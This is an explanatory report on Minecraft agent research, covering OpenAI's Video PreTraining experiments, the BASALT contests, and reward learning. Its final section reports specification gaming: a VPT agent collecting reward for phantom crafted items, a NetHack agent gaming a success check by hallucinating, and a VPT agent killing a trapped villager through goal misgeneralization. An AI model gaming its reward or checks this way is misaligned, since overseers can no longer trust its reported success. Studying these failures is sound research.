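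Building a house is also a fuzzy task, very similar to the one in BASALT, but Baker and colleagues counted items and did not have anyone judge the houses. OpenAI reports on its website that the model sometimes made a rudimentary shelter. The experiment is therefore good evidence that demonstrations of a fuzzy task can teach the basic skills it requires, but it provides little evidence about whether they taught the agent to build a house anyone would like.

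#### More data and bigger models

To test how much the online video contributed, Baker and colleagues trained models on between one hour and 70,000 hours of play. Without fine-tuning, a model needed more than 5,000 hours before it made any crafting tables. After fine-tuning on the house recordings, only the model trained on all 70,000 hours made stone tools. The extra video may not be the only reason for this last result, because that model had 0.5 billion parameters and all the others had 71 million. The smaller datasets also came from contractors, while the larger ones came from the web.

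Loss, the total penalty that training tries to reduce, is the usual measure of progress, but it did not reliably predict how well a model played. The 71-million-parameter model had the worst loss on online video, yet it played best without fine-tuning and made a few wooden tools. Fine-tuning on the house recordings reversed the order, and the largest model then played best. Baker and colleagues suspect that the large models had learned visual quirks of web video and quickly adjusted to the game's cleaner picture during fine-tuning. They say the weak link between loss and performance often slowed their progress.

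### Four attempts at a diamond pickaxe

In the reinforcement learning experiments, the agent had to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes, starting with nothing in a new world. A program can check whether it succeeded. The pickaxe requires three diamonds and two sticks, so the task goes further than the MineRL Diamond contests, where the goal was to get one diamond.

The reward function gives points for each item along the way, up to the quantity a player is likely to need. A full set of eight logs is worth 1 point, as are 20 planks, a crafting table or a stone pickaxe. Later items are worth more. A set of three iron ore is worth 4 points, as are three iron ingots or an iron pickaxe. Collecting the full quantity of every item before diamonds earns 24 points. Each diamond then adds 2.67 points and each diamond pickaxe adds 8, with no limit on either.

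The task was still hard with points for every step. After making an iron pickaxe, people often need more than 10,000 actions to find a diamond. The rewards can also encourage actions that make later steps harder. An agent with a wooden pickaxe can get cobblestone fastest by digging straight down, but it then leaves behind the crafting table it needs to make a stone pickaxe.

To save computing power, Baker and colleagues used a version of the model with 248 million parameters. Training took about 1.4 million episodes, or 16.8 billion frames, which is 2,100 times the limit in the main track of the Diamond contests. They compared four runs:

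| Starting policy | Penalty for drifting from it | Average reward | Furthest reliable progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | Almost 0 | None, only occasional sticks |
| Foundation model | Yes | About 13 | Iron ore and furnaces |
| Early-game model | Yes | About 25 | Iron pickaxes, with some diamonds |
| Early-game model | No | No more than about 4 | Crafting tables |

The randomly initialized agent sometimes got sticks by breaking leaves, but never learned to collect logs reliably. The foundation model learned every step up to mining iron ore and making a furnace, but not how to smelt the ore into ingots. Baker and colleagues think it tried smelting too rarely for the reward to affect it. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, instead attribute the failure to a glitch that rewarded it for items it had not crafted.

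The early-game model, the foundation model fine-tuned on the early-game videos, got past this obstacle. The house-building model could already make stone tools, and in a preliminary test it improved faster at first. But the early-game model overtook it after 800,000 episodes and showed signs of learning to smelt iron.

### How the penalty protects unused skills

The online videos included people smelting iron, so the foundation model may have learned something about how to do it. But an agent has to collect wood and stone long before it can use a furnace. While it learns these steps, each update changes parameters that also affect smelting, and no reward corrects the damage. The agent may lose the skill before it has a furnace, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

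To prevent it, Baker and colleagues added a penalty for acting differently from the pretrained policy:

penalty = ρ × KL(pretrained, current)

KL(p, q) = Σ p(a) × ln(p(a) / q(a))

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The sum runs over the possible actions a, and ρ sets the strength of the penalty. If the two policies are identical, the divergence is zero.

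Suppose an agent is at a furnace with iron ore, and the pretrained policy has a 10 percent chance of putting the ore in. The divergence is 0.02 if training lowers that chance to 5 percent, 0.14 if it lowers it to 1 percent, and 0.37 if it lowers it to 0.1 percent. The penalty therefore strongly discourages eliminating an action that people sometimes take.

A penalty that stayed strong would also stop the agent from improving on human play. Baker and colleagues started with a ρ of 0.2 and reduced it by 0.05 percent after each of about 4,000 rounds of training, so it ended at about 0.03.

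The penalty also changes how an agent explores. Many reinforcement learning algorithms give a bonus for unpredictable actions, and the run with the random start used one. In the other runs with a penalty, an agent that valued its options equally tended to do what a person might do. Collecting a single log takes 60 identical actions, so this is much more likely to make progress than acting unpredictably.

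Without the penalty, the early-game model stopped improving after 100,000 episodes. It collected only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables, all of which it could already get before reinforcement learning began. This run also used a learning rate nearly seven times lower than the run with the penalty. A poor choice of learning rate is unlikely to explain the difference, though, because the lower rate was the best of five that the team tried, and at the standard rate the agent did not even learn to collect logs. Each version ran only once, but that matters less when the gap is this large.

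In *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) found separate evidence in the dungeon game NetHack. They fine-tuned an agent that had learned the game by imitating another program. Ordinary fine-tuning made the agent worse, but fine-tuning with a similar penalty raised its score from about 5,000 to more than 10,000.

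The same penalty failed in Montezuma's Revenge and on a series of robot tasks. Both times, the pretrained policy could handle only the later stages, so the penalty kept the agent close to useless behavior in the early ones. Wołczyk and colleagues got better results by applying the penalty only to stored situations that the pretrained policy could handle. The pretrained Minecraft policy did not have this problem, because many online videos show people starting a new game.

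### The comparison with people

Contractors attempted the same task, which gives a human standard for the best agent:

| Item | Agent | People |
|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | Over 80% | 57% |
| Diamond | Almost 20% | 15% |
| Diamond pickaxe | 2.5% | 12% |

Baker and colleagues describe the agent as human-level at making iron pickaxes and mining diamonds. That is fair if only success rates are compared, but the agent had practiced this one task for the equivalent of more than 230,000 hours. It was also much worse than people at the last step, making a diamond pickaxe. About four in five of the people who found a diamond went on to make one, compared with about one in eight for the agent.

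The agent did all this with a memory of only 6.4 seconds. In *Interpretability in Action*, Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) report that it takes three to ten minutes to make a diamond pickaxe when it succeeds. They found that its network gives most weight to the last few frames and to some earlier ones, such as those showing a message about a new stone pickaxe. They suggest that these frames help it recognize which stage of the task it has reached.

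### When failure says little about the reward

The agent with the random start is the most useful of the four for understanding reward learning. Its reward function was good enough to train another agent to make diamond pickaxes, yet the randomly started agent gained almost nothing from it. If an agent trained with a reward model had failed in the same way, the failure would not show that the reward model was bad.

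A failure is much stronger evidence against a reward model when the agent is capable of doing the task. Suppose a team thinks its reward model is equally likely to be good or useless, and a useless one always leads to failure. If the agent starts from a random policy and would fail 99 percent of the time even with a good reward, a failure raises the probability that the model is useless only from 50 to 50.3 percent. If the agent starts from a policy that would succeed 80 percent of the time with a good reward, a failure raises that probability to 83 percent.

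*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis et al., 2020) had already described this problem. Researchers usually test a learned reward by training a policy on it and observing the policy's behavior. If the policy fails even though the reward is good, the paper calls the result a false negative. The test can also produce false positives. If people rank three options A, B, C from best to worst, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B, an agent will still choose A. The error appears only when A is unavailable and the agent chooses C, the worst option. *STARC* (2023) makes a similar criticism and adds that the test takes a lot of resources.

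Gleave and colleagues propose comparing the rewards themselves, without training an agent. Two rewards can give different numbers and still lead to the same best policy, for example if one is twice the other. Their method first removes differences that can't affect the best policy, then calculates the correlation r between the two rewards over many possible steps:

distance = √((1 − r) / 2)

The distance is 0 for rewards that agree perfectly and 1 for exact opposites. The measure works well on a benchmark with a known reward, but the waterfall task has no known reward. Gleave and colleagues suggest substituting a model trained on a large set of human judgments, though the comparison is then only as good as that model.

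*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger et al., 2023) found that a learned reward can work for the policy trained alongside it but fail to train a new one from scratch. When a new agent fails, exploration should therefore not automatically take all the blame, because the reward may also be at fault.

A control experiment could help to show whether an agent failed because of its reward model or because it could not learn from rewards. For the waterfall, researchers could train one copy of the agent on the reward model and another on a programmed reward for a simple part of the task, such as pouring water on a high slope. If only the second copy learned to do this, the reward model would be the likely cause of the first copy's failure. If neither learned it, researchers could conclude little about the reward model. The programmed reward would not have to measure beauty,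 because it would only test whether the agent could learn from a reward at all.

### Does the argument apply to BASALT?

Making a diamond pickaxe requires a long chain of items, each of which depends on the last. BASALT's tasks require no such chain because the agent starts with the items it needs. For the waterfall task, Shah and colleagues proposed giving the agent two buckets of water, although one is enough. The random agent's failure to collect logs therefore doesn't prove that it would also fail on these tasks.

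The waterfall is the clearest counterexample. An agent can pour water with a single button press if it is holding the bucket and pointing at a nearby block. A random agent may well do this by accident, and on a steep slope the water may even run downhill in a way that people prefer to a puddle. This gives it an advantage over the cloned baseline from 2021, which did not try to make a waterfall, because people would have attempts to compare. However, the random agent would probably stay near its starting point and could end the episode at any moment with a stray key press.

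The other tasks need longer sequences of useful actions. An agent needs no items to find a cave, but it has to keep walking in roughly one direction, and random steps tend to cancel out. To make even a small animal pen, it has to place about a dozen pieces of fence in a closed ring and then lead two animals inside. A house takes many more blocks. The agent already has the materials, but it still has to learn how to put them in the right places. Milani and colleagues report that even the 2022 agents, which could move around well, differed mainly in how well they placed blocks and how coherently they acted.

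A reward based on people's judgments may also be easier to learn from than the diamond reward. People can give credit for partial progress, as they did in Enduro. For example, they could prefer an agent that walks toward a good cliff to one that spins in place. This would help with exploration only if the agent already walked toward a cliff sometimes.

The run that started from the foundation model is a better comparison for the 2021 team NotYourRL, whose agent had also learned from human play before the team tried its reward model. The foundation model could already do most of the early steps and was trained with a programmed reward, but it still got stuck at smelting iron. The diamond experiments make it plausible that NotYourRL's agent got stuck in a similar way, but they don't rule out the possibility that its reward model was useless.

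The experiments also don't show that hard exploration problems always require human data, since the later agent Dreamer learned to collect diamonds without any. The randomly initialized agent failed with one particular algorithm, interface and amount of training.

### An agent that could not take instructions

Baker and colleagues rewarded their best agent for items in its inventory and did not test a learned reward. Their experiments therefore show that a behavioral prior can help an agent reach a goal that a program can check, but not that people's judgments could then teach it to make something beautiful or avoid damage. Jucys and colleagues later found that a Video PreTraining agent would attack a villager whom they had made to look like part of a tree.

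The foundation model also could not take instructions. It continued whatever a person might plausibly have been doing in the last few seconds. Players often announce their plans, so Baker and colleagues tried to teach the model to follow instructions using the captions available for about 17,000 hours of the videos. They fine-tuned a small version of the model with the captions as an extra input, then gave it sentences such as "I'm going to explore".

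This worked for a few simple activities. The agent traveled farther when the sentence was about exploring or finding water, and collected more seeds, wood or dirt when the sentence mentioned them. But the researchers could not get it to pick flowers or hunt animals. When they asked for a wooden pickaxe and it had the materials for a stone one, it often made the stone one, as most players would. When they told it to make a house, they saw no clear difference in its behavior.

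## The 2022 contest: adding a pretrained model

For the 2022 contest, the organizers gave every team the Video PreTraining (VPT) models, which had learned to move around, chop trees and place blocks by imitating online video. Most agents in the 2021 contest lacked these skills. Teams could now, in principle, use human feedback to teach an agent what makes a good waterfall or house. Two of the prizewinning teams tried to learn a reward from people's preferences, but neither beat the organizers' baseline, and a partly scripted system won again.

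### A better start and stricter controls

The four tasks stayed the same, but teams had many more recordings to learn from: 5,466 attempts at finding a cave, 4,176 at making a waterfall, 2,708 at building an animal pen and 778 at building a house, up from 40 to 80 per task. BEDD gives the total as 361 hours, although Milani and colleagues' retrospective on the contest gives more than 600. Players ended 95 percent of these episodes themselves instead of dying or running out of time, and Milani and colleagues count those episodes as successes.

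The switch to full mouse-and-keyboard control made scripting and reinforcement learning harder. A script could no longer craft an item with a single command, and a reinforcement learning agent had many more actions to choose from.

AIcrowd announced a $100,000 award for human-level play on at least three of the four tasks. To win it, a team needed judges to prefer its agent's attempts to human ones at least half the time. The normalized scores show how far the agents were from this standard:

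| Competitor | Average | FindCave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human 2 | 2.43 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 |
| Human 1 | 2.17 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 |
| GoUp | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 |
| UniTeam | 0.13 | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| voggite | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.43 | −0.20 | −0.18 |
| Baseline | −0.32 | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 |
| KAIROS | −0.36 | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.41 | −0.36 |
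| KABasalt | −0.38 | −0.57 | −0.23 | −0.41 | −0.31 |
| Random | −1.35 | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 |

The baseline was a VPT model the organizers fine-tuned by behavioral cloning on the new recordings. The retrospective's text gives GoUp an overall score of 2.09, but GoUp's four task scores in the retrospective's table average 0.73.

Overall, GoUp closed 42 percent of the gap between the baseline and the weaker human player. It closed 66 percent of the gap on waterfalls, 57 percent on houses, 31 percent on caves and 18 percent on animal pens. The human standard was demanding because the two players were experts who had helped create BEDD and knew what the judges would be asked.

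### GoUp: detectors, scripts and a walking model

GoUp noticed that all four tasks have the same outline. The agent walks around, looks for a suitable target, such as a cave or flat ground, and then does something there. The team used machine learning for the walking and looking, and wrote scripts for most of the rest.

GoUp handled walking with a VPT model fine-tuned on the cave recordings, which consist mainly of people moving through the landscape. To recognize terrain and animals, the team labeled images from the organizers' videos by hand and trained several networks on them. According to Milani and colleagues, GoUp used 10,000 images for caves and holes, 4,000 for animals, 10,000 for flat ground and 1,750 for mountaintops. Only 250 of these almost 26,000 images showed a mountaintop.

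In the animal task, the VPT model moves the agent while one network finds flat ground for the fence and another identifies animals and their positions. A state machine controls which part is active. The flat-ground network can be wrong, so a script checks its output by making the agent take a few actions and comparing the images before and after. If the ground is uneven, the script digs or places blocks to level it. If that fails, the agent tries elsewhere.

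To build a house, the agent ran fixed sequences of actions for pillars, walls and doors. These sequences worked only if the agent faced the right way, since an error of a few degrees could put a block in the wrong place. GoUp corrected the agent's direction with the Hough transform, a standard method for finding straight lines in an image. The program also used the image to work out which stage of construction the agent had reached.

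GoUp made the first clear progress on building houses in either contest, scoring 1.11 while the next-best team scored 0.04. In 2021, KAIROS had replayed one person's building actions without checking the result, and no team had stood out.

### UniTeam: copying the most similar situation

UniTeam finished second without writing rules for individual tasks or training a new policy. Its agent searches the recordings for a moment that resembles its own situation, then copies what the player did next. Malato, Leopold and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-shot Imitation Policy via Search in Demonstration Dataset*, describe the procedure:

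1. Before the agent plays, a VPT model converts every frame of the chosen recordings into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the current image and the frames just before it. The program stores each embedding with the player's action.
2. During play, the same model converts the agent's view into an embedding. The program finds the stored embedding with the smallest L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists.
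3. The agent copies the player's actions from that point on. At each step, the program compares the agent's new embedding with the next one in the recording.
4. The program searches again when the distance has grown to about twice its value at the last search, or after 128 steps (6.4 seconds).

Suppose the agent is crossing a meadow and copies a recorded player crossing a similar one. The player then reaches a forest, but the agent reaches a pond. The distance between the two embeddings grows, so the program switches to a recording of a player standing by a pond.

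After the contest, Malato and colleagues compared this method with others on the cave task. They gave each method the same 100 recordings:

| Method | Episodes with a cave found | Setup time |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 43% | 32 minutes |
| Fine-tuned VPT, small | 28% | 108 minutes |
| Fine-tuned VPT, medium | 33% | 135 minutes |
| Fine-tuned VPT, large | 24% | 212 minutes |
| GAIL | 0% | 347 minutes |

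The test was easier than the contest. Malato and colleagues chose 20 worlds that they knew contained caves and disabled the key that ends an episode. An agent succeeded if an image classifier detected a cave for 100 frames in a row, so the agent didn't have to recognize that it had finished. The small number of recordings also favored a method that needs no training. Even so, the short setup time was an advantage under the contest's limits. If fine-tuning time grows in proportion to the data, fine-tuning the small VPT model on all 5,466 cave recordings would take about 98 hours, slightly more than the four days teams had for all four tasks.

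The embeddings also help explain where UniTeam did well. In an earlier version of the work, *Behavioral Cloning via Search in Embedded Demonstration Dataset*, Malato, Hautamäki and colleagues (2023) found that the embeddings group frames mainly by appearance, so similar-looking fields from different recordings end up close together. This suits the cave task, where an agent can do well by reacting to the landscape, and UniTeam scored higher than any other agent on it. In the waterfall task, a hillside just before somebody pours water can look much like the same hillside a little later, apart from the bucket icon. The search may then copy a player who is at a different stage of the task, which could be one reason UniTeam did no better than average there.

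### Voggite: giving rare actions more weight

The third-placed team, voggite, tried to fix the baseline. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (Ishida, 2024) reports that on the waterfall task, the baseline emptied its bucket in random places and wandered on. On the building tasks, it ran around and occasionally dropped a fence or a block. Ishida, who built voggite's agent, blames the baseline's 6.4-second memory. An agent on a mountainside has to climb if its bucket is full and descend if the bucket is empty, but the view is almost the same in both cases.

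Voggite first sped up training by running the recordings through the VPT model once, storing the results and training only a small network on top. It also weighted each action by the inverse of its frequency. If a recording has 840 steps of walking forward and one step of pouring water, ordinary cloning gives walking 840 times as much total weight as pouring, while inverse weighting gives the two actions equal total weight.

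Ishida then added hand-written triggers based on the "use" action, which pours water and places blocks. Once the agent poured its water, a script turned it around, walked it backward for five seconds and ended the episode. In the pen and house tasks, the first "use" made the agent less likely to move and more likely to keep building.

Voggite scored 0.21 on the cave task, up from the baseline's −0.43. That task had no trigger, so the gain came from voggite's changes to training. The trigger probably helped with waterfalls, where voggite scored 0.43, second to GoUp among the agents. The trigger was less suited to the animal pen, since an agent that moves less after placing its first fence has trouble fetching two animals. Voggite scored −0.20 on that task, almost the same as the baseline.

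### Two attempts to learn a reward

KAIROS won in 2021 with a largely scripted agent. In 2022 it followed the organizers' stated aim more closely by trying to learn from people's preferences. Its method, Preference-Based IQ-Learning (PIQL), builds on the Inverse Q-Learning that team obsidian used the year before.

During training, the agent plays the game and people compare videos of its attempts. A reward model attached to the VPT network learns from these comparisons through the Bradley-Terry formula. The agent's Q-function estimates the future reward for each action. One part of the training objective makes it give high values to actions that people took in the recordings, and another part makes it predict the rewards that the reward model gives. In principle, the agent learns how to make a waterfall from the recordings and which waterfalls people like from the comparisons.

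Two more terms keep the policy stable. One penalizes it for giving low probability to the recorded human actions. The other is a Kullback-Leibler penalty, like the one in OpenAI's diamond experiments, but it compares the policy with its previous version instead of the original VPT model. This prevents sudden changes, but many small changes can still add up and erase skills, so the agent depends on the recordings to preserve them.

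KABasalt planned a similar sequence of imitation followed by learning from preferences. The VPT models were not compatible with the standard code libraries for imitation and reinforcement learning, so the team spent much of its effort writing policy and reward components to connect them. Milani and colleagues call this software the team's main contribution and report that the team was still developing its method after the contest. KABasalt's score is therefore weak evidence about learned rewards.

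KAIROS finished with −0.36 and KABasalt with −0.38, compared with −0.32 for the baseline. KAIROS was slightly better than the baseline on caves and houses and worse on the other tasks. The differences in overall score are too small to show that learning a reward did harm, and there is no sign that it helped. The contest did not include a version of the KAIROS agent trained without preferences, which would have been the fairest comparison.

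The contest's advisers awarded research prizes to both teams for their ideas. Milani and colleagues use KAIROS as an example of the tension between serving a contest's purpose and winning it. They recommend that future contests supply a wider range of baselines, so that teams have working code for methods other than behavioral cloning.

#### A follow-up with fewer controls

Members of KAIROS continued the work on an easier problem in *DIP-RL* (Novoseller, Goecks and colleagues, 2023). In tests, they found that the contest's 8,641 button combinations and 121 camera movements were more than the agent could learn to use with their data. They cut these to 24 and 9, then trained the agent to collect up to four logs, always starting from the same place in the same world.

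In the follow-up, a program made the comparisons instead of people. It marked every clip from 25 human recordings as better than every clip of the agent, as NotYourRL's program had done in 2021. After 800,000 steps of training, or 11 hours of play at normal speed, the agent had collected all four logs in its best episode, but its performance varied a lot between episodes.

Novoseller and colleagues also tested a simpler method, Soft Q Imitation Learning, which gives a reward of 1 for every step in a human recording and 0 for every step by the agent. Agents trained this way collected on average 13.8 percent more logs than agents trained with the researchers' own method. The researchers suspect that their reward model made learning unstable because it kept changing during training. Agents trained with either method collected more than twice as many logs as an agent trained on the true reward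 without recordings. So the benefit seems to have come from the recordings, and inferring preferences added no clear gain.

### What ten hours of feedback buys

AIcrowd's *MineRL BASALT Competition Challenge Rules* allows ten hours of live feedback, or 9,000 seconds per task if split evenly. The table shows roughly how many pairs of attempts a person could watch in that time if each attempt lasted as long as the average human attempt. The last column instead uses the average time judges took per comparison in the final evaluation.

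| Task | Average human attempt | Comparisons, watching both in full | Comparisons at the judges' pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | 60 seconds | 75 | 30 |
| MakeWaterfall | 84 seconds | 53 | 30 |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | 119 seconds | 37 | 28 |
| BuildVillageHouse | 391 seconds | 11 | 24 |

The judges' pace includes time spent answering a page of questions and writing a justification, both of which a team could skip. On houses, the judges took less time per comparison than it would take to watch two full human attempts. A weak agent that never ends its episode makes the problem worse, because two house attempts that run to the 12-minute limit take 24 minutes to watch, which leaves time for six comparisons.

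Each comparison also provides only one bit of information, as Novoseller and colleagues point out, because it answers an either-or question. Eleven such answers cannot train a network to recognize whether a house is attractive, matches its village and stands in a suitable place, unless the network has already learned most of this.

Shorter clips would allow more comparisons within the same budget. At three to five seconds per pair, as in the Atari and robot experiments, a team could get 1,800 to 3,000 comparisons per task, but few of those clips would show anything except walking. A team could instead show people the last ten seconds of each attempt and get about 450 comparisons. These clips would usually show the finished waterfall and the picture, but not any earlier damage.

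GoUp's labels were a more efficient use of people's time. At one second per image, somebody could sort its 26,000 images in about seven hours. Drawing boxes around caves and animals, which object detectors normally require, would take several times longer. Each label records a narrow fact that a script can use directly, such as whether the agent is on flat ground. The ten-hour limit did not apply to GoUp's labels, because the team collected them before submitting its agent.

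#### The shortage of practice

An agent also needs time to practice with a learned reward. The contest allows four days of computing, or one day per task. If the game runs at 100 steps per second, five times its normal speed, the agent gets 8.64 million steps in a day, enough for 600 full-length house-building episodes.

OpenAI's diamond-pickaxe agent trained on 16.8 billion frames, which would take more than five years at this speed. Running ten copies of the game at once would cut that to about 194 days, if the machine's single GPU could compute actions for all ten. BASALT's tasks are shorter than making a diamond pickaxe and may need much less practice. But even a thousandth as much practice would take almost two days with one copy of the game, and the agent would have only one day to train.

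KAIROS and KABasalt therefore had very few whole-attempt comparisons and little time to train on them. Their results show that learning a reward was impractical within the contest's limits, even with a pretrained model. The same methods might still work with the resources DeepMind had in the Playhouse, where people marked more than five million moments of play.

### What the overall scores hide

BEDD contains the judges' 3,049 overall choices and their answers to the specific questions on the form. Milani and colleagues count every question separately, for a total of 27,905 comparisons. They analyzed the answers for GoUp, UniTeam, the baseline, the random agent and the two humans.

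GoUp made waterfalls at close to the human rate, but it did worse on location and photography, moved less efficiently, and seemed less like a human player. This fits how the system works. A script can reliably empty a bucket once a classifier detects a mountaintop. The team's 250 pictures of mountaintops taught the classifier to recognize one, but no part of GoUp had learned to tell a scenic mountaintop from a dull one.

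On the cave task, GoUp had the opposite problem. Judges thought it searched reasonably well and headed for places where caves were likely, but it often failed to find one. Milani and colleagues suspect the cave detector. If they are right, the team should improve the detector rather than the walking model, but it could not have learned this from GoUp's overall cave score of 0.31.

No agent outperformed the humans on any criterion. A high score does not always mean skill. For example, the random agent could do well on avoiding harm to the village because it did so little.

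These findings rest on only 394 of the dataset's 3,049 comparisons, those between two of the six competitors in the analysis. If they were spread evenly, each competitor appeared in about 33 comparisons per task. With only ten worlds per task, judges also saw the same few attempts repeatedly. This is enough data to detect a large gap, such as the one between GoUp's waterfalls and its pictures, but too little to estimate a success rate precisely.

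#### Looking for an automatic judge

Milani and colleagues hope that researchers will use the judges' answers to build automatic judges, which would make testing cheaper. They don't want automatic judges to replace people in the final evaluation. Two results show that convenient substitutes can miss large differences.

One substitute is the tone of the judges' written justifications. Milani and colleagues used a program to classify each text as positive, neutral or negative. The texts were positive 92 percent of the time for comparisons that included a human player, 74 percent for GoUp, 66 percent for UniTeam, 65 percent for the baseline and 63 percent for the random agent. The differences among the four agents were not statistically significant, although the judges' choices put the baseline far ahead of the random agent. An automatic judge trained on tone alone could therefore hardly tell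 those two agents apart.

In their earlier paper, Malato and colleagues tried another substitute, MineCLIP, a network that scores how well a Minecraft video matches a written description. On the task of digging a hole, GAIL averaged 20.2 and the other agents averaged between 20.8 and 21.0. On finding an ocean, GAIL scored higher than all three fine-tuned VPT models. Yet GAIL never completed any of the four tasks in the same study that had a clear test of success, such as collecting a log. Either GAIL was unusually good at finding oceans, or MineCLIP's scores were a poor measure of whether an agent had done the task.

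### Did hand-written solutions fail as predicted?

Before the first contest, the organizers predicted that hand-written reward functions would fail and that scripts would take more work than learning. Shah and colleagues also hoped that scoring teams on four tasks would discourage hard-coding.

It did not discourage the winners from scripting. GoUp's victory is harder to attribute to chance than KAIROS's narrow win in 2021. GoUp beat every other team on three of the four tasks, even though its rivals also had the pretrained models. Four tasks were too few to make scripting impractical, especially once GoUp found an outline that fit all of them. This supports the LessWrong reader's case for testing agents on arbitrary instructions.

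GoUp won but remained far below both human players overall. Even on waterfalls, its best task, it closed only two-thirds of the gap between the baseline and the weaker human. The scripts did best where a fixed sequence of actions can accomplish much of the task, as with pouring water or raising a wall. They did much worse on the animal pen, where the agent has to respond to wandering animals.

Both winners also relied heavily on people. KAIROS used about 82,000 labeled images and GoUp almost 26,000, and both trained their walking policies on human recordings. Shah and colleagues had predicted that good performance would require human feedback, and they were right in the contest's broad sense of the term, which includes labels and recordings. But that definition is so broad that almost any team using machine learning would have confirmed the prediction. If human feedback means only that people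 judge an agent's behavior and the agent learns from their judgments, the prediction was wrong, because neither winner needed it.

The prediction about effort is hard to check because nobody recorded how long each team worked. UniTeam's result suggests that learning from recordings took less effort, since the team placed second with a method that needed no labels and about half an hour of computing to prepare 100 recordings. GoUp's extra labels and scripts gave it a much higher score.

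The two contests didn't contradict the claim about reward functions, but they didn't seriously test it either. Shah and colleagues describe no hand-written reward among the top three teams in 2021, and the descriptions of the 2022 prizewinners don't mention one. Experienced teams may have avoided such rewards because they expected them to fail, but we can learn little about how well the rewards would have worked from teams that didn't use them.

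The success of scripts isn't evidence against the claim, because a script has to do less than a reward function. GoUp's program needed only one acceptable way to make a waterfall, whereas a reward function has to score everything an agent might do, including things its designer never imagined. In GoUp's script, the mountaintop classifier only has to be right about the views the agent sees while walking normally, and a mistake results in one bad waterfall. If an agent were trained with the classifier's output as its reward, it would look for whatever view scored highest. This could be a patch of snow against the sky, in which case the agent would have no reason to climb the mountain.

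## Unintended and harmful behavior observed in Minecraft agents

Nobody trained an agent on GoUp's mountaintop classifier, so its loopholes remain hypothetical. In OpenAI's Video PreTraining (VPT) experiments, an agent exploited a real loophole by collecting rewards for items it had never made. Other researchers later found that the finished diamond-pickaxe agent would kill a villager, and that a version trained on house building raided villages. These are individual cases, most without counts or controls, so they are weak evidence of how common such behavior is, though good evidence that it can occur.

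### The phantom crafting table

Minecraft players can craft an item by clicking on it in a recipe book, which moves the ingredients into a crafting grid. Dharna and colleagues report that a VPT agent learned to click on an item and close the inventory before the grid filled. The item then appeared in the inventory without using up any materials. The agent could not use it, and the game did not record a crafting event, but the reward function counted the item as obtained.

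An agent gets a point for a phantom crafting table but can't use it to make a wooden pickaxe, so it can't go on to mine stone. The reward function also gives a point for only one crafting table, so an agent that already has this point from a phantom presumably gets nothing extra for making a real table, except through the items the table lets it make.

Those later rewards are worth little to the agent at first. In the diamond-pickaxe experiments, each action of delay reduced the value of a reward by 0.1 percent. According to Baker and colleagues, a skilled player needs about 970 actions to make a crafting table, 1,390 to make wooden tools and 2,790 to make stone ones. At that pace, when the agent makes its table, the point for a wooden pickaxe is worth 0.999^420, or 0.66, and the point for a stone pickaxe is worth 0.16. If the agent makes the wooden pickaxe in only one attempt in a hundred,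 the expected value of that point falls from 0.66 to less than 0.01. A real table, which uses up four planks, is then worth hardly more than a phantom one.

The exploit becomes less worthwhile once an agent can reliably make and use tools, because a phantom table then makes it lose all the rewards that follow. Dharna and colleagues report that the exploit did not occur when training started from the early-game model, which had been trained further on videos of people starting a new game. The researchers thought this model had a stronger habit of crafting properly. That is plausible, although the model still made no tools at all before reinforcement learning.

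The remedy was therefore a better starting policy rather than a corrected reward. Rewarding crafting events would have been a more direct fix, since phantom items don't produce them. The better starting policy worked in this case, but it left the loophole open for any later agent that might benefit from exploiting it.

#### How far the exploit explains the failure

The researchers suspected that phantom crafting was the main reason the agent trained from the foundation model did not even learn the steps needed to make a pickaxe. That failure doesn't fit the published results, in which that agent learned to mine iron ore and make furnaces. Mining iron ore requires a stone pickaxe, so the agent must have made real tools.

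The two accounts may describe different runs, or different stages of one run. The agent's furnaces may also have been phantoms, which would have earned it the reward for a furnace but left it unable to smelt iron, the step where it got stuck. Nobody has tested this guess. Jeff Clune worked on both papers, so the description of the glitch is probably reliable, but it appeared four years after the experiments and includes no figures on how often the agent used the glitch.

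#### Better exploration can expose more loopholes

A similar case in NetHack suggests that the problem is not specific to Minecraft. Researchers trained an agent with Motif, a method that turns a language model's judgments about progress into a reward model. The task was to find a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down in the dungeon. The agent registered a success in 40 percent of attempts, far more than earlier methods, but it never left the first level. It had learned to kill and eat a yellow mold, which makes the player hallucinate, so that monsters appear to change at random. When a nearby monster happened to look like the Oracle, the program that checked for success recorded one.

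Earlier agents had not found this trick, and the researchers suspected that the language model's guidance had led their agent to rarer parts of the game. Training on human play may have had the same effect in Minecraft. The randomly initialized agent never learned to collect logs reliably, so it was unlikely to find a glitch in the recipe book, whereas the foundation model had been trained on thousands of hours of footage of people crafting. A behavioral prior helps an agent explore, but it also makes the agent able to find more of the reward function's mistakes.

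### The villager mistaken for a tree

Jucys and colleagues looked for a failure in the finished diamond-pickaxe agent. Image-recognition networks often rely on an object's surroundings, so the researchers wondered whether the agent would mistake something under leaves for a tree trunk. In ordinary villages, the agent sometimes attacked villagers standing under leaves, but they ran away and it stopped attacking.

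The researchers then built a scene in which the villager could not run. They replaced the trunk of an oak with a villager in brown clothes, left the leaves and some logs above him, and held him in place with four invisible blocks. The agent usually went up to him and hit him several times. In about 30 percent of episodes it killed him, which takes around 20 punches.

#### A wrong goal or a wrong perception

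Jucys and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent in an unfamiliar situation competently pursues a goal its designers did not intend. This can happen even when the reward function is correct. Suppose an agent gets a point for each log, and everything under leaves in its training worlds is a tree. "Collect wood" and "hit whatever is under leaves" then earn the same reward, so training can't distinguish between them. If the agent learns the second rule, the mistake appears only when something else is under the leaves. In specification gaming, by contrast, the unwanted behavior earns a high reward during training.

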